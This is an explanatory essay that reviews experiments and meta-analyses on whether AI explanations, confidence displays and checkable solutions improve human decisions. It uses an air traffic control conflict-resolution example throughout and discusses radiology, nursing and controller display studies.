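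Several press reports covered this study in 2026. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a revised version with a less favourable result for explanations, in which recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales. The increase in wrong rejections came largely from reviewers following mistaken advice to reject. A rejection counted as wrong if an independent panel of experts would have let the entry through, and nobody yet knows whether those ventures would have succeeded. The conference paper and the version Wright quotes differ on whether advice with a rationale is better than no advice, but in both, adding rationales to the advice increased compliance without improving decisions.

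Rationales may not stop everyone from thinking. In the early account, reviewers who clicked more while considering an objective reason to fail an entry were more likely to overrule the AI, especially when they saw a rationale. Some may have used the rationale as a list of things to check, though reviewers who were already sceptical may simply have clicked more. Most of the reasons for B's left turn can be checked in this way because they concern distances and times. A rationale for delaying one airline's flight rather than another's would be closer to the subjective criteria on which reviewers deferred to the AI.

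### The pooled results

Single experiments depend heavily on the task and the people in them, so researchers also pool results in a meta-analysis. To combine scores from different tasks, they convert each comparison into an effect size, here Hedges' g:

g = J × (M1 − M2) / s

M1 and M2 are the average scores of the two groups, and s is the standard deviation within the groups, which measures how widely individual scores spread. J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. If unaided people average 60 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means people with AI average about 65 per cent. A negative g means the first group did worse.

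*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes an automated successor, in which AI agents find papers, extract the numbers, and repeat the search as new work appears. The successor covers only generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and almost none of its studies were in the earlier synthesis.

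| | 2024 synthesis | AutoAnalysis, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Effect sizes | 370 from 74 papers | 1,955 from 420 papers |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | g = 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | g = 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | g = −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | g = −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), from 171 effect sizes |
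| Gain over people alone when the AI gives an explanation | No significant difference | Larger (p = 0.002) |

The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals. On average, people do better with AI than without it, but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, would do alone. Air traffic control is work that a person has to remain in charge of, and Vaccaro and colleagues accept that for such work the comparison with unaided people can be the relevant one.

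Relative skill had a large effect in the 2024 synthesis. When the person alone was better than the AI alone, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment that used the same screens and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. They hypothesise that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. If so, a skilled controller may benefit considerably from a mediocre AI, but may perform worse with an excellent AI than that AI would alone.

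In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed in 2024, whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to how much people with AI outperformed people alone, or to how far they fell short of the better of people or AI working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers should give explanations less attention. That goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the results varied greatly for reasons other than chance, and differences in tasks, participants and types of explanation could hide a modest benefit.

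In the 2026 result, experiments in which the AI gave explanations showed a larger gain over unaided people. This looks like a reversal, but it does not show that the explanations caused the larger gain, because AutoAnalysis compares one set of experiments with another and the two sets may differ in many ways. Suppose that AI help produces a gain of g = 0.7 in decision tasks and 0.3 in creative tasks, and that explanations add nothing to either. If 80 per cent of the experiments with explanations involve decisions, but only 40 per cent of those without, the average gains will be 0.62 and 0.46, and the whole difference will come from the tasks.

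The baseline is also a problem. Each effect size for this result compares people who have AI with people who have none, so the "explanation" set can include experiments that never tested AI advice without an explanation. Alufaisan and colleagues would have been misled if they had left out the group that received only advice.

Vaccaro and colleagues call their analyses of such factors exploratory because the factors overlap and because the team tested many of them without correcting for the number of tests. The overlap is the more serious worry. A p-value of 0.002 would remain significant after a standard correction for up to 25 tests, but no such correction can separate the effect of explanations from the effect of the tasks in which researchers used them.

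Increased compliance could also produce this pattern. The gain over unaided people was larger when the AI alone was stronger than the person (p = 0.007), as it mostly was in decision tasks. When the AI is stronger, anything that makes people follow it more will tend to raise their scores, even an explanation with no useful information. If explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, the person and the AI together should also come closer to the better of the two alone, or do better than it. Vaccaro and colleagues report no such link for explanations, though they had far fewer experiments in which to find one. They do report one for dividing a task so that the person and the AI handle different parts (p = 0.031).

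The automation can introduce errors. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage by hand. An auditing agent from a different developer agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions on which abstracts to keep and 83 per cent of those on full papers. It found no wrong numbers in its sample of 30. Smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over unaided people, possibly because some small experiments with disappointing results were never published.

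### Explanations with feedback

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the pooled results are too pessimistic because most experiments give people no chance to learn. They reviewed the 74 papers in the 2024 synthesis and found that participants were given the right answer after each case in only ten. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice.

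When people had explanations but no feedback, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.3), but its interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations become useful once people can learn when they accompany good advice and when they accompany bad advice.

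This is plausible, but the positive estimate rests on only 24 effect sizes, and none of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. Two of the experiments described above also count against it. Alufaisan and colleagues and Marusich and colleagues both gave feedback after every case, and in neither experiment did explanations improve accuracy over plain advice. Perhaps 20 or 50 cases are too few to learn from. A controller would get far more practice over a career, but her feedback would be incomplete, since she would see whether the turn she ordered worked but seldom whether the alternative would have.

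### Accuracy and explanation in one experiment

Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) varied both explanation and accuracy in *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*. Their 30 participants diagnosed anomalies, working out what had gone wrong with the help of recommendations from an AI agent. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups, whose agents had high, medium or low accuracy. Everyone completed one session with explanations of the agent's recommendations and one without. The researchers counted correct diagnoses and timed them, and used questionnaires to measure trust, mental workload, confidence and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on and what will happen next).

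Participants performed better in the sessions with explanations. They also reported more trust, more confidence and better situation awareness. The agent's accuracy significantly affected performance, workload and confidence, but not trust or situation awareness.

| | Explanations | Agent's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Higher | Significant effect |
| Trust | Higher | No significant effect |
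| Situation awareness | Higher | No significant effect |
| Confidence | Higher | Significant effect |
| Mental workload | Not among the reported gains | Significant effect |

Advocates of explanation can fairly cite this experiment because it compares explained advice with plain advice and measures performance objectively. Explanations also raised trust, but the agent's accuracy had no detectable effect on it, even though people ought to trust an accurate agent more than an inaccurate one. Participants may have judged the agent by how well it explained itself. Another possibility is that accuracy did affect trust, but the study was too small to detect it. Each participant worked both with and without explanations, so the researchers could compare each person with themselves. To study accuracy, they had to compare different people in groups of about ten, which would reveal only a large effect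 on trust.

For the same reason, the experiment cannot rank the two factors. Nor does a gain averaged over all three groups show that explanations protected the people with the poor agent. People with an accurate agent do better if they follow it more, people with an inaccurate one do better if they catch its mistakes, and a benefit to one group can hide a loss to another. (Clinical experiments that deliberately give wrong advice are a more direct test.)

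Explanations helped here but not with judging incomes, perhaps because operators could check what they were told. An operator who learns which readings point to a fault can often look at the readings and see whether they fit. Someone who reads that a person is married and has a degree still cannot tell whether that person earns a lot. If this is the reason, conflict resolution is closer to fault diagnosis than to judging incomes.

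In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Alex Chan (2026) reports another case in which explanations improved accuracy. Participants made lending decisions with an AI's predictions of who would default. In a secondary experiment, the explanations complemented information that only the participant had, which is when Guo and colleagues would expect them to help, but participants undervalued them. In the main experiment, people whose bonuses depended on repayment sought out the predictions but avoided the explanations, apparently because they preferred not to learn that the AI was penalising non-white or female borrowers. How much people want an explanation is therefore a poor measure of how much it would help them.

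### Showing confidence instead of reasons

A display can also show the user how likely the advice is to be right, without explaining why. In 2020, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that a confidence score for each prediction helped people adjust their trust to the case, but that this was not enough to improve their decisions. Marusich and colleagues, however, report that people in their 2024 experiment made better decisions when they saw how uncertain a prediction was than when they saw the prediction alone. They found no such improvement in a later experiment with persuasive paragraphs, which drew on the same selection of income and student cases. This suggests that confidence is more useful than reasons, but the two experiments used different AI systems, so they do not compare the two directly.

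A confidence score for each case can do something that an overall track record cannot. Suppose that an AI is right 80 per cent of the time, and the user, working alone, is right 70 per cent of the time on any kind of case. If she knows only these averages, she should always follow the AI, and she will score 80 per cent. Now suppose that the AI marks two thirds of its answers as 95 per cent certain and the rest as 50 per cent certain, and that both figures are correct. She can follow the confident answers and use her own judgement for the others, which gives

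2/3 × 0.95 + 1/3 × 0.70 = 0.87

The user gains nearly 7 points without learning any of the AI's reasons, but only if the scores are accurate and she does better than the AI on the cases where it is most often wrong. If those cases are also hard for her, she gains little or nothing, however well she has adjusted her trust.

The pooled evidence is less favourable to confidence displays. In the 2024 synthesis, neither showing the AI's confidence nor explaining its advice made a significant difference, though the warning about comparing different experiments applies here too. Confidence displays can also slow people down. Marusich and colleagues describe a study by Bo and colleagues (2025) that tested ways to steer people's reliance on an LLM's answers to law-school admission test logic questions. A disclaimer that stayed on the screen tended to improve appropriate reliance. The alternatives,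 which included highlighting uncertainty, could reduce overreliance but also made people slower.

People who see only an explanation may infer a level of confidence from it. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), also cited by Marusich and colleagues, found that people tended to overestimate an LLM's accuracy when it explained its answers. An explicit margin of error could correct that impression. The controller's screen might show "CPA 8.0 miles, give or take 1" for the 10-degree turn and "5.4 miles, give or take 1" for the 5-degree turn, so she could see at once that the smaller turn might fail. But the margin has to come from past errors in similar weather, not from the wind data that the program used for the turn.

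## Can an explanation reveal that the AI is wrong?

The main safety argument for explanations is that they help people catch the AI's mistakes. Average scores can't test this, because they can rise even when people accept more wrong advice. In a better test, researchers include advice they know is wrong and report separately how people respond to it.

### Predicting emergencies

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods ran a large experiment of this kind on remote patient monitoring, in which nurses follow patients' data and judge who is likely to need urgent care. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses took part. Each participant rated their concern for ten patients on a scale from 0 to 10. They always saw a chart of the patient's demographic details, vital signs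 and laboratory results. In some conditions they also saw the AI's estimate of how likely an emergency was, its annotations of the relevant data, or both. Good performance meant high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the others.

More accurate predictions improved performance by 50 to 60 per cent. When the AI was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100 per cent, even when the annotations did not support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away", and the annotations had very little effect on how concerned people were.

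Ohio State University does not define these percentages in its announcement. A fall of more than 100 per cent would make sense if the researchers measured the gap between people's concern for emergency patients and their concern for stable ones. Suppose people working alone rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 4 for stable ones, a gap of 3. If bad predictions change those averages to 4 and 6, the gap becomes −2, a fall of 167 per cent. On this reading, people worried more on average about stable patients than about emergency patients, but they did not necessarily get every case wrong.

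This result weakens the safety argument, because evidence against the prediction was on the screen and made almost no difference. The screen's design may partly explain this, though. A solid red bar is hard to ignore, and people might have paid more attention to the annotations if they had seen them first or if the prediction had been less prominent.

### Good explanations of wrong answers

Advice can be right or wrong whether or not its explanation is accurate. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) studied all four combinations. Its 85 participants were doctors and medical students, most of them trained in reading chest X-rays but not specialist radiologists. For each X-ray, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and participants said whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right 70 per cent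 of the time.

Each participant judged 20 X-rays in each of four conditions: with the AI's suggestion alone, or with the suggestion plus a heat map, a short written explanation, or both. Three radiologists had judged beforehand whether each suggestion was right and how accurate each explanation was. Kayser and colleagues then split the explanations into more and less accurate halves, and named the four combinations of right or wrong suggestion with more or less accurate explanation.

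| | More accurate explanation | Less accurate explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Convincing | Confusing |
| AI is wrong | Misleading | Revealing |

A misleading explanation might correctly describe a shadow in the lower lung but wrongly attribute it to pneumonia. The reader checks for the shadow, finds it, and accepts the wrong diagnosis.

Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, participants did worse with text alone than with a heat map alone (by 6.2 percentage points) or with both (by 7.3 points). When the AI's suggestion was wrong but the text was mostly accurate, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than with no explanation. The explanation caused this overreliance, and making it more accurate would not have prevented it.

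Explanations did help when their quality matched the quality of the advice. In the convincing and revealing cases taken together, combining text with a heat map raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation. This benefit remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, though some of the study's other effects did not. Heat maps also exposed some errors, as advocates of explanation hope they will. When participants rightly rejected a suggestion, they rated less accurate heat maps as more useful, presumably because a map that highlights the wrong part of the chest makes the mistake easier to see.

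Participants nevertheless ranked the text best on average and heat maps worst. They thought the AI was 17 per cent less accurate with heat maps than with text, although the same program made the suggestions in both cases. With text and heat map together, they spent 43.1 seconds per X-ray, compared with 36.0 with no explanation.

*Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) found that a good explanation can mislead experts too. The researchers asked 136 people to name the birds in 12 photographs each, and classed 83 of them as experts based on a short test. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer with an explanation, and then answered again. The explanation was either a written description or three photographs of supposedly similar birds. The AI was wrong about half of the birds. Half of the explanations were incorrect, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong.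 The researchers counted a set of photographs as correct if all three showed the species the AI had named, even if that was the wrong species.

The cases that matter most for safety are those in which an expert named the right bird and then saw the AI name the wrong one. In these cases, experts kept their own answer 57 per cent of the time when the three photographs did not match the AI's answer, but only 29 per cent of the time when all three matched. Matching photographs show only that the AI can find pictures of the bird it named, even though they look like strong evidence.

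Written descriptions did not have this effect on experts. The study also had no group that saw the AI's answer without an explanation, so experts might have given way just as often to plain advice. It shows that matching photographs hide errors better than mismatched ones do, but not that they are worse than nothing. (Kayser and colleagues did include plain advice, which makes their evidence on overreliance stronger.)

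### How much an odd explanation reveals

Both experiments suggest that a user should become suspicious when an explanation looks wrong. How suspicious depends on how often the AI errs. Suppose that 70 per cent of wrong advisories come with an explanation that looks odd, but only 10 per cent of right ones do. If the AI is right with probability p, the probability that an oddly explained advisory is wrong is

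0.7(1 − p) / [0.7(1 − p) + 0.1p]

At p = 0.7, the accuracy in the X-ray experiment, advice with an odd explanation has a 75 per cent chance of being wrong, and the user should usually reject it. At p = 0.99 the chance is only 6.6 per cent, so about 14 of every 15 odd explanations would accompany good advice. As in the earlier break-even problem, the better the system, the more good advice the user rejects for each error she catches.

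An odd explanation could still prompt the user to check the advice. But if she checks 15 advisories and finds only one fault, she may stop checking and learn to ignore the explanations, which then won't help her catch errors.

### Other experiments with clinicians

Other clinical results are mostly averages, which makes them less informative about errors. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with the AI's predictions and 88.5 per cent when they also had heat maps, but the last gain was not statistically significant. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, participants diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. One group saw the AI's predictions and their probabilities,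 and the other also saw which parts of the face had influenced the predictions. The support had limited impact on overall diagnostic performance. Participants still found it useful, especially when it agreed with their own reasoning, which is worrying if explanations are meant to expose mistakes.

A few studies did not test whether explanations help users notice AI errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit in its title, but the researchers used only cases in which the diagnostic advice was correct, so participants could score well by agreeing every time. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a study of clinicians' views on warnings that a patient may deteriorate, also paired accurate predictions with explanations of varying quality. One of its aims was to make sure that clinicians would not disregard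 a correct prediction because of a flawed explanation. That aim is sensible, but a hospital also needs to know what happens when the prediction is wrong.

### When checking is easier than solving

Fok and Weld (2022) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation is useful for a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. For this to save effort, verifying the answer must take less work than solving the problem from scratch.

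Their main example is a maze. An AI tells someone that a path connects the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, she has to trust the AI, ignore it or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws the path, she can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Solutions to many mathematical problems are also hard to find but quick to check.

The benefit can be large. Suppose that the AI is right with probability a, the person working alone is right with probability h, and she can always tell whether the AI's answer is correct. She accepts the right answers and solves the other problems herself, so she is right with probability

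a + (1 − a)h

In an example from Fok and Weld, a person who can check an AI's answers improves from 80 to 82 per cent accuracy with an AI that is right only 10 per cent of the time. A person who is right 90 per cent of the time reaches 99.5 per cent with an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time. If she could not check the answers and knew only these averages, she could do no better than follow the AI and be right 95 per cent of the time.

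Checking can also save time. If checking an answer takes c seconds, solving the problem takes s seconds, and the AI is right a fraction a of the time, the user's average time is c + (1 − a)s. This is less than s whenever c is less than a × s. A controller who needs 5 seconds to check a turn and 40 to work one out would take 7 seconds on average with an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time.

Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations from earlier experiments. Explanations led the person and the AI to do better together than either did alone in only five of these tests, and all five used explanations that people could check, such as a path through a maze. In three others the pair also did better than either alone, but this also happened when people saw only the AI's answers and its confidence. Most of the remaining tests used lists or highlights of the features that had influenced the AI.

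Lists of an AI's reasons fail in two ways. The AI can make a bad decision for a credible reason, and then the list looks fine. It can also reach the right answer for a bad reason, and then a user who rejects the answer because of the list makes a mistake. Even if she avoids that mistake, she still has to solve the problem herself.

The theory fits the evidence well, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were known. Unless researchers decide this beforehand, they can claim that any explanation that worked must have allowed checking. Fok and Weld also make a testable prediction. Suppose a maze has three exits and the AI picks one as the nearest. They expect that drawing the path to that exit would not improve on what the person or the AI does alone, because the person still cannot tell whether another exit is nearer. Drawing the shortest path to each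 of the three exits should help.

The path through the maze is useful however the AI found it, and so are reasons that a controller can check on her radar. Fok and Weld limit this claim to single decisions. They accept that a true account of the AI's reasoning may help engineers find faults in the AI or help users learn over time what it can do.

### A bad turn for aircraft B

Suppose the AI mistakenly proposes that B, one of the two crossing aircraft, turn right by 10 degrees. One display draws the resulting tracks and gives the CPA as 2.4 miles. This is below the 5-mile minimum, so the controller rejects the turn within seconds, without needing to know why the AI proposed it.

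Another display lists what influenced the AI: distance to the crossing point (41 per cent), relative speed (27 per cent), wind (18 per cent) and aircraft type (14 per cent). These figures are invented. The factors are sensible, but the same list could accompany the correct turn to the left. To find the mistake, the controller has to work out the geometry herself, as she would have done without the AI.

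Even if the CPA shows that B will pass A at a safe distance, it does not show that B will stay clear of a third aircraft or that no other turn would use less fuel. As with the three exits, she would need to see the alternatives to judge whether the proposal is the best one.

Errors in the AI's data can also make the CPA wrong. Suppose the AI places B 3 miles further from the crossing point than it really is, and proposes a left turn of only 3 degrees. It will predict a CPA of 6.6 miles, but the aircraft will pass 4.4 miles apart. The reason "B should pass behind A" would be true and would make the turn look better, like the accurate descriptions that accompanied wrong diagnoses in the X-ray experiment.

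Morey and his colleagues would like a machine to show people how it is mismatched with the world, even when it cannot detect the mismatch itself. An explanation that the AI generates from its own data cannot easily do that. In *Ecological interface design*, Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017) argue that air traffic controllers still have to judge the machine's decisions, because the data behind them may be unreliable. Their display, the solution space diagram, helps controllers do this by showing which headings and speeds would bring an aircraft into conflict. The controller can see whether a proposed turn falls in a danger zone and which aircraft creates that zone. If the zone is not where the radar picture suggests it should be, something is wrong with the data.

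An earlier paper on the same kind of display, *Ecological Interface Design* (2016), reports that one feature of the display improved the detection of sensor failures, especially in complex traffic. This is encouraging because controllers have the least attention to spare when traffic is complex. But bad advice can have other causes, and the display would be less help if the AI had perfect data but gave too little weight to an approaching storm.

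### Better explanations, more training and more expert users

Defenders of explanation can reply that these experiments failed because they used lay people, poor explanations and too little training.

The complaint about lay people is the easiest to answer, because doctors and medical students also relied too much on the AI in the X-ray experiment, and experienced birders gave up correct answers. Expertise still helped the birders, who kept a correct answer more often than non-experts did with both kinds of explanation. Specialist radiologists might also have resisted the misleading text better than Kayser's participants. The patient-monitoring study provides less evidence about experts, since only 12 of its 462 participants were licensed nurses.

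Poor explanations also cannot fully account for users' failure to notice the AI's errors. Kayser and colleagues had radiologists rate every explanation for accuracy, and when the AI was wrong, the more accurate explanations did more harm. The same was true of the photographs that Spitzer and colleagues showed to their experts. A defender of explanations can answer that designers should make them easier to check instead of more accurate or more fluent. Fok and Weld hold the same view, so the disagreement is about how many tasks allow explanations that are easy to check.

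Fok and Weld think few explanations can reveal that the AI is wrong. They count medical applications among the tasks whose usual explanations users cannot check, and they note that chance limits what anyone can verify. For example, a nurse cannot check at noon whether a patient will collapse at six. An X-ray reading may be a little easier to check, since text can name a sign of disease and a heat map can show where to look for it, which might be why text and heat maps worked better together. Conflict resolution is more like the maze, because a controller can compare a predicted distance with a known minimum, although the wind and the pilot's response remain uncertain.

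None of these studies rules out that training helps. Spitzer and colleagues gave participants no training and no feedback between birds, and Kayser and colleagues did not study how people's use of the AI changes over time. The Ohio State researchers warn that brief training is not enough, which leaves open what longer training could do. Researchers could test this by training half of a group of controllers on faulty advisories. They would then give everyone a long run of mostly good advisories, some with explanations and some without, and count how many of the bad ones each group accepts.

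The bad advisories in such an experiment would have to be rare. The AI was wrong about 30 per cent of the time in the X-ray experiment and half the time in the bird experiment, which gave participants good reason to stay alert. A controller who has seen a thousand good advisories in a row has much less reason to examine the next one, so she may miss errors that the people in these experiments caught.

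## Do air traffic controllers prefer a solution with or without reasons?

All the experienced controllers and most of the students preferred a solution without reasons, the plainest of three displays, in the experiment that compared the options most directly. The experiment was part of ARTIMATION, an EU-funded project on AI in air traffic management, and Hurter and colleagues published the main results in 2024. The implications for the wider disagreement are less clear, because the plain display held more information than its name suggests and the published results don't show which display led to safer decisions.

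### The three displays

The genetic algorithm that produced the advisories tries many sets of flight paths for the aircraft in a conflict and proposes the best set it finds. Because such a program has no chain of reasoning, an accurate explanation can only show which sets it tried and how each one scored.

The solution-only display drew each aircraft's path in its own colour, marked the instructions along the path in the order the controller should give them, and showed the smallest distance between the aircraft. The heat map overlaid this picture with green areas, which contained safe paths that the program had explored, and red areas, which contained paths that led to conflict. A controller could see from where green met red how long she could wait before turning an aircraft. The storyboard was a series of pictures showing the solution at successive moments. It could also include a less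 efficient alternative and a "limit solution", which showed what the controller would have to do if she did not act right away.

For the crossing aircraft A and B, the solution-only display would show B's left turn and the figure of 8.0 miles. The heat map would add a green area to the left of B's current path. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same project, puts the boundary between green and red at 7 miles, so left turns would become green at about 8 degrees. The 5-degree turn, which gives 5.4 miles, would be red even though it is legal. The storyboard would show B turning, passing behind A and rejoining its route. The storyboard's limit solution might show B making the same turn three minutes later and clearing A by only 5 miles.

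Fennedy and colleagues object that these displays differ in transparency rather than explanation, because each reveals more without ensuring that the controller understands more. That seems too strict for the heat map, which shows why B should not turn right. But the map leaves out the reason some experts wanted. They noticed that the program tended to move few aircraft, whereas they would sometimes move several so that no single flight was disrupted too much. They were unsure which factors the program had taken into account, and could not learn this from a green area on the map.

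### What the participants did

The experiment had 21 participants: 11 experts and 10 students according to the paper's methods section, but 10 experts and 11 students according to its abstract. The methods section is probably right, because Cartocci and colleagues and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) give the same numbers. Seven of the experts were instructors, and the other four were former controllers who had moved into research or training. The students were about to leave their training centre for their first posts.

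According to CORDIS's *Transparent Artificial Intelligence and Automation to Air Traffic Management Systems*, the project recruited people through ENAC, the French civil aviation school, and through the researchers' contacts. Hurter and several of his colleagues worked at ENAC, so some participants may have known the people who built the displays. That could have made their feedback on the new designs kinder, but the experts were still unconvinced.

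For each conflict, participants watched a 45-second video of the traffic, viewed one of the displays for 30 to 60 seconds, drew the solution they wanted to give, and answered questions. Each person worked through three conflicts with each display, the first as a warm-up, and the researchers varied the order of the displays and the conflicts. They took the traffic from a 2016 recording, placed it in a fictitious sector and altered it to create conflicts. They made some conflicts harder by adding aircraft to the conflict or changing the surrounding traffic, and three controllers checked the difficulty. Participants also wore an electroencephalography (EEG) headset, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp.

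### Easier to understand, but no clearer why

Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages below come from nine experts. Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2022) reported them as preliminary results in *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm*, and the 2024 paper repeats them alongside statistical tests on the whole sample.

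| Statement | Solution only | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution was easy to understand (easy conflicts) | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| The solution was easy to understand (hard conflicts) | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| I understand why it was generated (easy conflicts) | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| I understand why it was generated (hard conflicts) | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| I felt confident when using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
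| The tool improved my situation awareness | 3.00 | 3.11 | 3.22 |
| I would like to use this tool in the future | 3.22 | 2.33 | 2.78 |
| I like the new interface | 3.78 | 2.67 | 2.22 |

(The 2024 paper gives 2.23 instead of 2.33 for future use of the heat map, but nine whole-number ratings cannot average 2.23.)

In both easy and hard conflicts, the experts found the solution easiest to understand on the plain display, which gave no reasons. The gap of 0.89 between the plain display and the heat map in easy conflicts amounts to eight points in total across nine people, a small group for precise comparisons. In the whole sample, though, people also reported understanding the AI's output significantly better with the plain display than with the storyboard (p = 0.030).

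The scores for understanding *why* weaken the case for explanation more. Both of the fuller displays were meant to show why the program had chosen its solution, but neither made the experts feel they understood why any better. Scores in easy conflicts had little room to improve, but the displays made no difference even in hard conflicts, where the average was only 3.44. Asking people to predict the program's next solution might have revealed a benefit that these ratings didn't capture.

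Hurter and colleagues measured acceptability by combining the last two statements in the table. In the whole sample, the plain display scored significantly higher than the heat map (p = 0.033) and the storyboard (p < 0.001). This difference came mostly from the experts, who rated the plain display significantly higher than the heat map (p = 0.021) and the storyboard (p = 0.002). The students found all three displays more acceptable than the experts did, and their ratings did not differ significantly between displays.

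The displays did not differ significantly in trust, which the researchers measured with the single statement about feeling confident. Among the nine experts, the plain display scored lowest, though all three averages were close to neutral. The 2022 paper concluded that more explanation increases trust and situation awareness without making decisions less efficient, but its differences are too small to support that. The rise in situation awareness from 3.00 to 3.22 is a total of two points across nine people, and the rise in trust with the heat map is a total of three.

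### Which display they chose

In the debriefings, all 11 experts said they preferred the plain display, although one also liked the idea of the heat map. (The 2022 paper reported this preference for eight of the first nine.) Of the ten students, six chose the plain display, three the heat map and one the storyboard. The 2024 paper also says that students generally favoured the heat map, but its own count does not support this.

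The experts' preference for the plain display is very unlikely to be due to chance. If they had picked one of the three displays at random, all 11 would have chosen the plain one about once in 177,000 experiments. The students' preference could be due to chance, since six or more of the ten would have chosen the plain display at random about once in 13 experiments.

The experts said the plain display was clear and let them decide faster. It resembled the tools they already used and left the rest of the radar picture visible. One said that controllers "have one second to understand the proposal by a tool". The experts found it hard to tell which aircraft were in conflict when coloured areas covered the paths, and they objected to the red because on their screens red means that immediate action is needed.

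Several of these complaints concern the drawing more than the idea of giving reasons. A designer could easily change the red to another colour, for example. The heat map also had supporters, mostly students, who liked being able to work out their own solution from the green areas. This leaves room for things the program may not know about, such as turbulence. One participant thought that an area was easier to remember than a number of degrees. The solution space diagram that Borst and colleagues describe gives controllers similar freedom to choose their own solution.

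### Two aircraft, or three or more

Most participants thought the AI's solutions were not useful when only two aircraft were in conflict. In the 2022 paper, four of the nine experts held this view. They thought the plain display could help with three or more aircraft, and said they would be more willing to accept advice when traffic was complex or their workload was high.

There is a simple reason why help becomes more useful as aircraft are added. With n aircraft, the number of pairs that must stay apart is

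n(n − 1) / 2

Two aircraft form one pair, three form three pairs, and five form ten. If a third aircraft, C, is flying to the left of B, the turn that takes B safely behind A may bring it too close to C. The controller has to keep all three distances in mind at once, while a program can check them all instantly.

In most of the debriefings, participants considered the heat map and the storyboard less useful in complex situations, even though the reason for a solution is harder to see there. They did not expect to have time to read an explanation, and every extra aircraft adds more coloured areas to the heat map or more to follow in each storyboard picture. In simple conflicts, the experts could see the reason for themselves. Many participants wanted to call up the tools on demand, which would avoid some of the clutter but still take time at the busiest moments.

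These are opinions, and the ratings are a weak test of them. Hurter and colleagues classed conflicts as easy or hard based on the surrounding traffic as well as the number of aircraft involved. The plain display was rated easier to understand than the heat map by about the same margin in easy conflicts (0.89) as in hard ones (0.78). If explanations became less useful as conflicts became harder, that margin should have been larger in the hard ones.

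### Brain activity

The EEG results hint at the opposite preference. The researchers calculated an approach-withdrawal index, which is meant to capture whether a person is drawn to something or wants to avoid it:

index = α(right) − α(left)

Here α is the strength of the alpha rhythm over the right or left front of the brain. The alpha rhythm weakens where the brain is more active, so a high index means relatively more activity on the left, which researchers associate with approach motivation.

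The students had the highest index with the heat map (p = 0.1 against the plain display and p = 0.07 against the storyboard). The experts' index was higher with the storyboard than with the plain display (p = 0.088). None of these differences was significant at the 0.05 level. Hurter and colleagues suggest that the experts at first reacted favourably to the storyboard and turned against it only when they thought about using it at work. They also suspect that the plain display had an advantage in the questionnaires because the experts were used to such solutions.

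That may be so, but the index could equally reflect interest in something new and colourful. Immediate attraction also may not count in a display's favour. Participants worried that the storyboard would cause cognitive tunnelling, and a display that attracts a controller more strongly could make this worse. If a controller thinks about her job and decides that a display would slow her down, that judgement is surely a better guide to whether she could use it than her immediate attraction to it.

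Cartocci and colleagues later compared the plain display with the heat map in what appear to be the same 21 people. They reported that the heat map significantly reduced mental workload, calculated from EEG (p = 0.034), and increased willingness to use the tool (p = 0.048). Their willingness measure combines the same two statements as the acceptability score in the 2024 paper, where the plain display scored higher, so at least one paper must be wrong if both describe the same answers.

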